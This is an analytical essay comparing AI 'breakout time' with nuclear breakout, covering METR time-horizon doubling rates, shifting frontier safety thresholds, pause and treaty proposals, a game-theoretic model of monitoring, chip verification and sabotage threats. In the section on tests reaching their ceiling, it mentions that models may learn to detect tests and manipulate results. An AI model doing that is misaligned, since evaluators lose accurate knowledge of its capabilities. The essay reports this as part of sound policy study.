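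The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets no fixed interval between assessments either. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the case for releasing them. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to give a warning before the next assessment, and may test more often if progress is using up this buffer.

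The companies had good reason to drop numbers they could not support. But outsiders could have checked whether a company tested every three months, and it is much harder to check whether a change in capability was "material". The IAEA has kept its fixed deadlines despite their weaknesses.

### Evidence on distance and rate

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the most widely used measure of distance to dangerous capability. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task takes people when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The length doubled 7.7 times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or about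 once every four and a half months.

Published doubling times range from less than three months to more than six. METR's January table gives 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates are around four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the task lengths for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at the four-month rate.

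OpenAI's classifications of its own models provide another measure, specific to cyber capability. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach "High" in any category it tracked. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability. About seven months later, on 1 September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at "Critical", the top level.

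OpenAI had treated the first model as High only as a precaution, so that model may not have reached the level, and the true interval may have been shorter. The company also defines the levels itself and decides when a model meets them. In 2025 it removed the Low and Medium levels from its scale. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes this change because those levels had helped readers judge how dangerous a model was, even though they triggered few restrictions. With only two levels left, outsiders learn little about a model's progress between them.

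On 7 August, 25 days before the classification, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It began a limited release two days after the classification. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) also reports that the company paused some of its training in August. The classification came before the release, as it should under such a policy, but by then the capability already existed inside the company.

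For most other actors, the time depends on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once such a model has a dangerous capability, anyone with suitable computers has it too. When a dangerous capability appears in a closed model, the lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore the most time there is to prepare before it becomes widely available.

That lag is hard to state in months. In September 2026 Xiaomi reported that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, ahead of the other open-weight models Xiaomi cited. The best closed models had scored 53 early that month, and then another closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 58, which widened the gap from about 7 points to about 12. To convert the gap into months, an analyst would need to know when a closed model first passed 46 on the same version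 of the index, which had changed that month. A lead in average scores may also differ from a lead in a dangerous skill.

### An illustrative estimate

If the dangerous capability were completing tasks that take a skilled person 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, then reaching it from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would take log₂(167 / 12), or 3.8, doublings. The 167-hour threshold is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that danger begins there.

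| Assumed doubling time | Time to 167-hour tasks | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | 25 months | March 2028 |

All three doubling times come from published analyses of similar data, yet the longest is more than twice the shortest. The choice of target matters about as much, since raising it to two months of work adds one doubling time, or three to six and a half months depending on the estimate.

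The times in the table are for the leading developer. If open-weight developers reached each level six months later, everyone else would have the capability then too. A thief who copied the leading model would have it almost as soon as the leading developer did. Breakout time therefore depends on the actor, and a published figure means little without the actor it applies to.

The final stage is also slower for AI than for uranium, where only about 1% of the work remains after 60% enrichment. An AI developer whose models can complete tasks half as long as the target still needs a full doubling, which takes as long as any earlier one if the rate is steady.

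### No agreed significant quantity

AI has no shared figure like the IAEA's 25 kg, which nuclear analysts use in their calculations. By December 2025 twelve developers had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet European law, says that the company's other framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

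Anthropic's thresholds changed repeatedly in 2026. In February, a model met the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help teams seeking weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May, the threshold became whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons whose effects could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The May version is clearer about what the model must do, and it compares the model with the best AI available in 2023, so the baseline does not rise with each release. But distances to the February threshold cannot be compared with distances to the May threshold.

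Anthropic has had even more trouble defining automated AI research. In February, a model would cross this threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers asked whether that meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic chose the first. It rewrote the threshold again in July, so that a model now crosses it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, in a way likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

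Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used a different test, which a model could meet by tripling the pace of improvement in algorithms. Whether the two tests are equivalent depends on how much progress comes from computing power and how much from algorithms. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means 81-fold growth. Tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement also gives 81-fold growth, 27-fold from algorithms and threefold from computing power. But if computing power grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency twofold, doubling the overall rate would require 64-fold growth, while tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement would give only 32-fold. A model would then meet Google DeepMind's test first.

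A shared AI threshold would also need more updating than the significant quantity, because better defenses change how dangerous a model is but not how much uranium a bomb needs. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for lowering a model's safety level if defenses against biological or cyber attacks improved.

### Tests that run out at the top

METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A stronger model might therefore score about the same, much as estimates of Iran's breakout time stayed near a week while its uranium stock grew.

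A lower limit on a model's capability still gives an upper limit on the time remaining. A model that can do 16-hour tasks is at most 3.4 doublings from 167-hour tasks, or about 13 and a half months at four months per doubling. The actual time could be much less, so a test that has reached its ceiling can show that time is short but not that enough is left.

Extending the measure is slow because someone has to time people on the tasks. If METR added 30 tasks of 167 hours each and had three people attempt each one, the timing alone would take about seven and a half person-years. Several teams could share the work, but models would keep improving in the meantime.

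The lower limit may also be too low. A model can fail a test because the testers did not know how to elicit its best performance, or because the developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper bound on what such a model can do. Its review a year later found that some tests had left out basic techniques for improving performance.

When tests can no longer distinguish between models, developers rely on judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective assessments than it wanted. In a later policy, the company also recognized that models may learn to detect tests and manipulate the results.

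### Progress that may speed itself up

AI models already write software that developers use to build their successors, whereas a centrifuge does not improve the next centrifuge. The rate of AI progress may therefore depend on how far it has already gone. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework said that fully automating AI research could lead to "hyperbolic growth", in which each step takes less time than the one before.

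The evidence that this has begun comes mostly from the developers. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. Epoch AI, an outside research group, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the years before.

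The same index gives the best evidence against further acceleration. Since 2024 its top score has grown by about 14 to 16 points a year, with no clear further acceleration through September 2026, even though the use of AI inside the laboratories increased greatly. The doubling times of about four months are also longer than METR's 89 days, when acceleration should have made them shorter.

One reason may be that choosing questions and judging results still limit research, so faster coding would speed it up only a little. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Anthropic also says in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress.

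Automation could be contributing to progress even if the overall rate is steady, because other sources of growth, such as the supply of computing power, might be slowing while AI makes up the difference. Anthropic decided in July that this case would not count as crossing its threshold, because the slowdown could go on offsetting the gains. The public evidence fits a faster rate since 2024 better than a rate that keeps rising, but the early stages of a feedback loop would look the same.

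Moderate acceleration would change the illustrative estimate less than one might expect. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months. With a first doubling of four months, the 3.8 doublings take:

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months to 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% longer | 17.5 |
| The same | 15.2 |
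| 10% shorter | 13.2 |
| 20% shorter | 11.4 |

Over this distance, the disagreement about the present doubling time matters more than any of these changes, but acceleration matters more over longer ones. If each doubling took 20% less time than the last, the formula would give infinite capability after 20 months. Something would stop the process before then, but nobody knows what or when.

Developers would also need time to notice an acceleration. Suppose the doubling time for task length fell from four months to two, and developers needed six months of results to be sure. By then, task length would have doubled three times instead of the expected one and a half, and models could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as planners had assumed. Google DeepMind can test more often when progress speeds up, but only after someone notices the change.

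## Proposals to guarantee a minimum AI breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, an essay posted online proposed an AI pause modeled on the JCPOA. It defined the limit as a length of time, whereas other proposals for a pause used a level of capability or an amount of computing power. Governments would decide which capabilities they feared, then permit an AI system only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach those capabilities.

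### A limit set by time

The author named two such capabilities: fully automated AI research, in which systems improve their successors without human help, and helping to carry out attacks with engineered viruses. The permitted level has to be well below these because AI systems speed up work on their successors. A system 80% of the way to a dangerous capability might be harmless, but a violator could use it to cover the last 20% faster than the previous 20%, perhaps before anyone noticed.

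Governments could lengthen the breakout time by limiting the chips any one organization may hold, which slows progress from a given starting point, or by deleting the most capable models, which moves the starting point back. As an illustration, the author suggests that permitting GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting the older Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The author favors deleting at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

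The body running the pause would tighten the limits if the breakout time shrank. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, it might order the destruction of the newest permitted models. Nobody could recall an open-weight model released above the ceiling, so in that case the body would reduce the number of chips each organization could hold.

The JCPOA had no rule for tightening its limits when the estimated breakout time fell. The limits would have stayed the same even though they no longer guaranteed a full year of breakout time once Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. An adjustable limit would have solved this only if Iran had agreed to give up more whenever the estimate fell. Under an AI pause, such a rule might require a government to destroy its best model because a leak in another country had shortened the estimated breakout time.

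### Testing the two to three years

The author aims for a breakout time of two to three years in order to be confident of one, because an estimate wrong by a factor of three would reduce three years to one, but one year to four months. This margin is sensible, but two ordinary errors together could still leave less than a year. Published doubling times for the length of task AI models can complete range from 89 to 196 days. If planners assumed 196 days and the true figure was 89, a planned 36 months would turn out to be 16. If models also became dangerous once they could complete tasks a quarter as long as planners had thought, it would be ten and a half months.

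The author concedes that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary but defends it as giving slow institutions time to react, since many hold their top-level meetings once a year. But the year also has to cover detection. If other governments took eight months to discover a hidden project, they would have four months left to react. The proposal sets no target for detection and leaves the design of chip monitoring to others.

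By the essay's figures, the target would also be hard to reach. The author believes that at the current pace the leading companies are one to two years from fully automating AI research, and that open-weight models are six to eight months behind them. This puts open-weight models 18 to 32 months from full automation. Deleting every closed model would therefore provide two years only if the true figure is in the upper part of that range, and could not provide three. The rest would have to come from limits on chips. If quadrupling the number of chips only doubles the speed of research, stretching 18 months to 36 would require cutting the number of chips to a quarter.

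Deletion is also hard to verify, because inspectors who watch a company erase one copy of a model cannot establish that no other copy exists. When Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium, by contrast, inspectors could weigh what remained.

The author contrasts AI with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb doesn't speed up production of the other half. That is true of the amount of uranium but misleading about the enrichment level, since the last step, from 60% to 90%, is also very short.

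### Why more chips mean less warning

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how long a pause between two rival countries could last in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), published that November. The leader is six months ahead of the follower, and both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. Gan asks what happens if the follower secretly resumes while the leader waits. The follower's progress comes from two sources:

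speed = own research + δ × gap

The second term is diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to the follower. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month (δ = 0.106) and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, twice its original lag.

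Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of a country's own research. A secret program that starts one year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, and one that starts two years in can do it four times as fast. The gap between the countries stays the same during the pause, but the later the follower starts, the less time it needs to close it.

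The response window is the time the follower needs minus any delay before the leader can restart its own program. The table shows this window assuming the leader can restart immediately.

| Secret program starts in month | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter it | Cost of monitoring, as a share of the gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 67% |
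| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 120% |

The last two columns come from a game in which each country chooses whether to keep to a pause or cheat. In arbitrary units, a country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it breaks out and the other fails to respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. If monitoring exposes the violation in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the other country would get 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

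If monitors would expose a violation at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if:

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

For this to hold, mw must be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times m. Since each gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, neither will accept a cost above 1.5, which limits m to 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months, the shortest window at which the countries will accept enough monitoring. The follower's window falls to that length in month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation is no longer worthwhile.

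If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation is possible through month 31.8. The game no longer applies after that, because the rest of the 36-month pause is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up, and the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.79 months and cannot reach an agreement.

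### What Gan assumes

Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, both of which are judgments, from *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI. Gan also assumes the growth of computing power, its effect on research, the cost of monitoring and the values behind the four payoffs, and writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control. The fall from 12 months to 5.74 follows from the technical assumptions alone. The 18.9-month limit also depends on the payoffs and monitoring costs, and Gan does not present it as a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

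The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. It would be month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months, or if the leader could restart only after a two-month delay. Gan also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window shrank as chips accumulated, cooperation could end as early as month 12.4. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the baseline cost. The September essay treats China as an easier partner for a deal than Iran was, because its relations with the United States have been less hostile. Gan's result is a reason to doubt this, since a rival closer behind leaves less time to respond.

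In this model, deterring cheating also takes much less monitoring than giving useful warning. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would expose a violation in time in only 32% of cases. Raising that to 90% would take 0.192 findings a month, at a cost of 5.2, more than three times what each country gains from cooperating. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of catching a violator in time would therefore lose more than it gained from the agreement from the first day.

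On the other hand, overtaking the leader may matter less than the model implies. Even if the follower cheated from the start and the leader never noticed, the leader would restart after 36 months and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The response window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could attack while ahead.

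The model also assumes that the secret program has all the research capacity of the follower's normal program, which keeps growing. Inspectors who tracked nearly every chip would prevent this. If the follower could hide only 1.5% of its chips, its own research would run at about 12% of normal speed, and Gan's simpler formula, which ignores growth in computing power, gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12. If inspectors also kept new chips from reaching the hidden project, the window would not shrink. Chip growth would then be dangerous mainly in an open breakout, in which a government expels the inspectors and takes over its own data centers.

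### Two designs for a pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the halt for as long as necessary, potentially decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, including some trained with several times the 10^24 limit.

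The coalition would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 would take two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and about four years to reach the prohibited level. With current methods, an unmonitored group of chips within this limit would therefore be too small to break the ban quickly.

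That protection would not last if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years, the same 16 chips could match the capability of today's 10^24-operation run in about five months. The transformer alone cut the computing power needed more than sevenfold. The draft therefore bans research that advances toward superintelligence, and would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research.

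In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a different design, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. The fullest outside account is *Introducing Plan A* by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centers that both can audit. The two countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

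| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted capability | Roughly today's | Rises to the level of top human experts by 2035 |
| Chips | Existing ones keep running under monitoring | Many more, in audited data centers |
| Research | Bans work that leads toward superintelligence | Makes research public while trying to slow progress in algorithms |
| Length | As long as necessary | To about 2040 |

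Neither design guarantees a long breakout time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that abandoned the treaty might build superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist. A site with 100,000 H100s could do 10^24 operations in under six hours and a thousand times as many in under eight months. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could add a decade or more to the breakout time, but Scher and colleagues chose to preserve the benefits of existing AI and rely on monitoring and enforcement. The Agreed Framework similarly left North Korea's fuel rods at Yongbyon under inspection.

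Under Plan A, the breakout time would become even shorter. By 2035 both governments would have data centers on their own territory containing AI systems that match the best human experts. Such systems could presumably automate AI research, which is one of the two dangers in the September essay. The plan depends on keeping them physically contained and monitored, so a government that took over its data centers would need almost no time to reach the dangerous capability. The plan's five-year pause is also more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example.

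Plan A's planners worry more about hidden chips. They estimate that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In their scenario, such a project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million in early 2029, half of them used for AI research. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the hidden project would move at about 7% of the normal pace and take 14 years to make a year's progress. This calculation makes the estimate plausible but leaves out any methods the project learns from others. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" about its covert-project estimates and wrote that many members had different intuitions.

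Publishing research makes this more likely. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which researchers find a way for AI to learn on the job from small amounts of data. Because all research is public, every company and any covert project learn of it at once. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement, one critic argued that someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make limits on large data centers useless. Defenders replied that the plan tries to slow progress in algorithms, and that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, either could secretly use it.

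MIRI's draft comes closer to guaranteeing a minimum breakout time because it would stop progress much further from the danger. It would also require governments to give up far more and to police research, which the leaders of both countries would find hard to accept. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist.

### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The effect is as hard to measure as it was with centrifuge parts, because that requires knowing how fast Chinese companies would have advanced with free access to the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The controls could have kept China from parity, or they could have had little effect and the gap could have another cause.

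Gan simulated the effect of hardware restrictions. The first row is the baseline.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion from the leader is half as fast | 14.9 |

In this model, halving the spread of methods gains about twice as much time as halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. This follows largely from the assumption that the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader. If the assumption is right, protecting algorithms and preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) may be more useful than further limits on chips. These results do not show what actual export controls have achieved.

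Chip controls could still target a single supplier, which centrifuge controls could not. The September essay notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on Zeiss in Germany for the optics. Several rival countries had makers of centrifuge materials, and Kemp found that a small team could build a simple centrifuge from ordinary materials. Nobody has built a comparable lithography machine that way. Governments that controlled ASML's output could limit the growth in the most advanced computing power that shortens the window in Gan's model.

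These controls would not reach chips already in use, and a country denied chips has a strong reason to develop its own, as Iran did with centrifuge parts. Chinese companies already design AI chips and make them in China, though without ASML's most advanced machines. The United States' use of chip controls to stay ahead of China also conflicts with both designs for a pause, which need China's help to control the supply.

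### Inspecting data centers

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a United Nations advisory board, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, since AI developers cannot do without it. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centers are doing what their owners claim and that nobody is hiding others. The IAEA had the same two tasks in Iraq, where it verified the declared nuclear sites but failed to detect the hidden ones.

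Governments could start some of this work immediately, without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras so that the chips cannot leave unnoticed. Chips could also report their own location, a more technical option that would reduce the number of visits. Scher and colleagues warn that owners could avoid this reporting by refusing to update a chip's software, and would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access.

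The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, so counting them does not show how they are being used. Plan A relies on devices that would let the two governments see which is happening without revealing trade secrets. Alexander estimates that the devices would take one or two years to get ready.

How many chips inspectors must find depends on the agreement. If they found 98.5% of a million chips, they would still miss 15,000, more than 900 times the number MIRI would allow outside monitored sites. Those 15,000 could do 10^24 operations in about a day and a half. The same inspections could therefore satisfy Plan A, which assumes some chips will stay hidden, but would fall far short of what MIRI's draft requires. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of hidden chips determines the danger, not their share of the total.

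The political obstacles may be larger than the technical ones. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, found workable ways to verify some agreements but expected severe political difficulty with detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Data centers may also hold military work and trade secrets. Iran refused inspections partly because it feared they would reveal targets, and a government takes the same risk if it shows a rival where all its chips are. Gan's monitoring cost omits this risk, so his model probably understates the drawbacks of cooperation.

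Officials must also decide what an anomaly means. A mismatch of a few thousand chips could be a bookkeeping error or the start of a hidden project, and the time they spend arguing about which it is reduces the time left to respond.

### Threatening sabotage

A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would use the threat of sabotage to deter states from racing for AI dominance. If a state tried, its rivals would secretly degrade its training runs or, in the extreme case, attack its data centers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. MAIM's proponents think AI powers already face this threat of sabotage because training projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

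Rivals can carry out this threat only if they can tell when a project has become dangerous. With Iran, other governments could see the enrichment plants and watch the stock of 60% uranium grow. From outside, a dangerous training run can look like ordinary commercial use, and an improvement in algorithms may not be visible at all. Even OpenAI, with full access to its own model, needed 25 days to determine whether Astra was at the Critical level. A foreign intelligence agency would know less, so its government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The threatened state also cannot be sure of staying within the limit, because nobody has defined it.

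Proponents could answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. A government that knows its data centers are vulnerable may stay well short of anything that looks like a bid for dominance, and leaks, spies and unusual purchases would sometimes expose such a bid. This argument is reasonable for very large, visible projects, but weaker when several companies are improving their systems at about the same speed, because no single step then looks like a bid for dominance.

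Sabotage may also delay AI less than it delayed enrichment. When a plant with 9,000 centrifuges loses 1,000, a breakout takes 12.5% longer. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a country that loses the same share of its chips needs only about 6% longer. Destroying a data center doesn't destroy a model if copies exist elsewhere. A state that expects an attack also has good reason to spread out or bury its chips, which would make later inspections harder.

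The threat would be most useful against an open breakout from an agreement, because inspectors would already have recorded where the chips were and their expulsion would be a clear signal to act. Plan A goes further and proposes placing each side's newest computers where the other side could reach them if the deal collapsed. This would shorten response time, but each government would have to accept that a rival could destroy its most valuable machines, perhaps by mistake.

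### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

The nuclear analogy is strongest for physical equipment. Like centrifuges, the most advanced AI chips are specialized machines that developers need in large numbers, and their supply chain is narrower than the centrifuge supply chain ever was. Large data centers use so much electricity that they are harder to hide than a small centrifuge plant.

Chips are a closer match for centrifuges than for enriched uranium, the counterpart used in the September essay, because chips and centrifuges both determine the speed of the work. Enriched uranium is more like a trained model, which stores work already done. Uranium is much easier to control, since stealing 50 kg leaves a shortage that inspectors can find, while copying a model removes nothing from the owner's inventory. Releasing an open-weight model is like giving every country a stock of partly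 enriched uranium, and the release cannot be reversed.

Methods also spread, and each improvement makes every existing chip more useful. The separative work needed for a bomb, by contrast, has not changed since the 1940s. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling threefold a year, a limit that leaves a three-year margin today would have to be about 27 times stricter in three years to allow only the same capability. Alexander accepts that an agreement that doesn't depend on trust becomes impossible once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous system, and he hopes to finish the work before then.

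Inspectors would first have to find the AI chips that already exist. Companies in many countries own millions of them, and there is no international inventory, whereas Iran's centrifuges were at two known plants when the deal began. Scher and colleagues expect the search to require purchase records, power data, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

Most of those chips also do commercial work, as civilian centrifuges do. But while the owner of a power reactor loses nothing if its fuel stays at reactor grade, AI companies compete by offering more capable systems, so a ceiling on capability limits what they can sell. AI companies also have many customers, whereas Iran had few for its uranium, and governments now depend on the growth these companies bring.

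### The case against a pause

Scher and colleagues concede most of the drawbacks. A halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

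Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Their objection is strongest against a long halt, because people would die of diseases that AI would have helped cure, and those deaths count against a halt even if the risk was real. Alexander takes this seriously and writes that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. His answer assumes that transformative AI is close. If AI will bring only a few useful inventions by the 2040s, he writes, he is wrong and the plan matters little.

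A pause could also make AI progress faster and more dangerous once it ended. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes chips built up during a slowdown as "dry tinder" for this reason, but says a simple slowdown is probably still better than none. Freezing the number of chips would remove this risk, but also the growth meant to persuade governments and the public to accept Plan A.

Finally, critics can argue that such agreements may not last long enough. The JCPOA had been in force for 28 months when the United States withdrew. Plan A needs cooperation from 2029 to 2040, and MIRI's halt might need it for decades. After the JCPOA collapsed, Iran took almost four years to reduce its breakout time to about a week, because it first had to enrich the uranium. If governments kept adding chips during an AI pause, they would already have the machines for a breakout on the day the pause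 ended.
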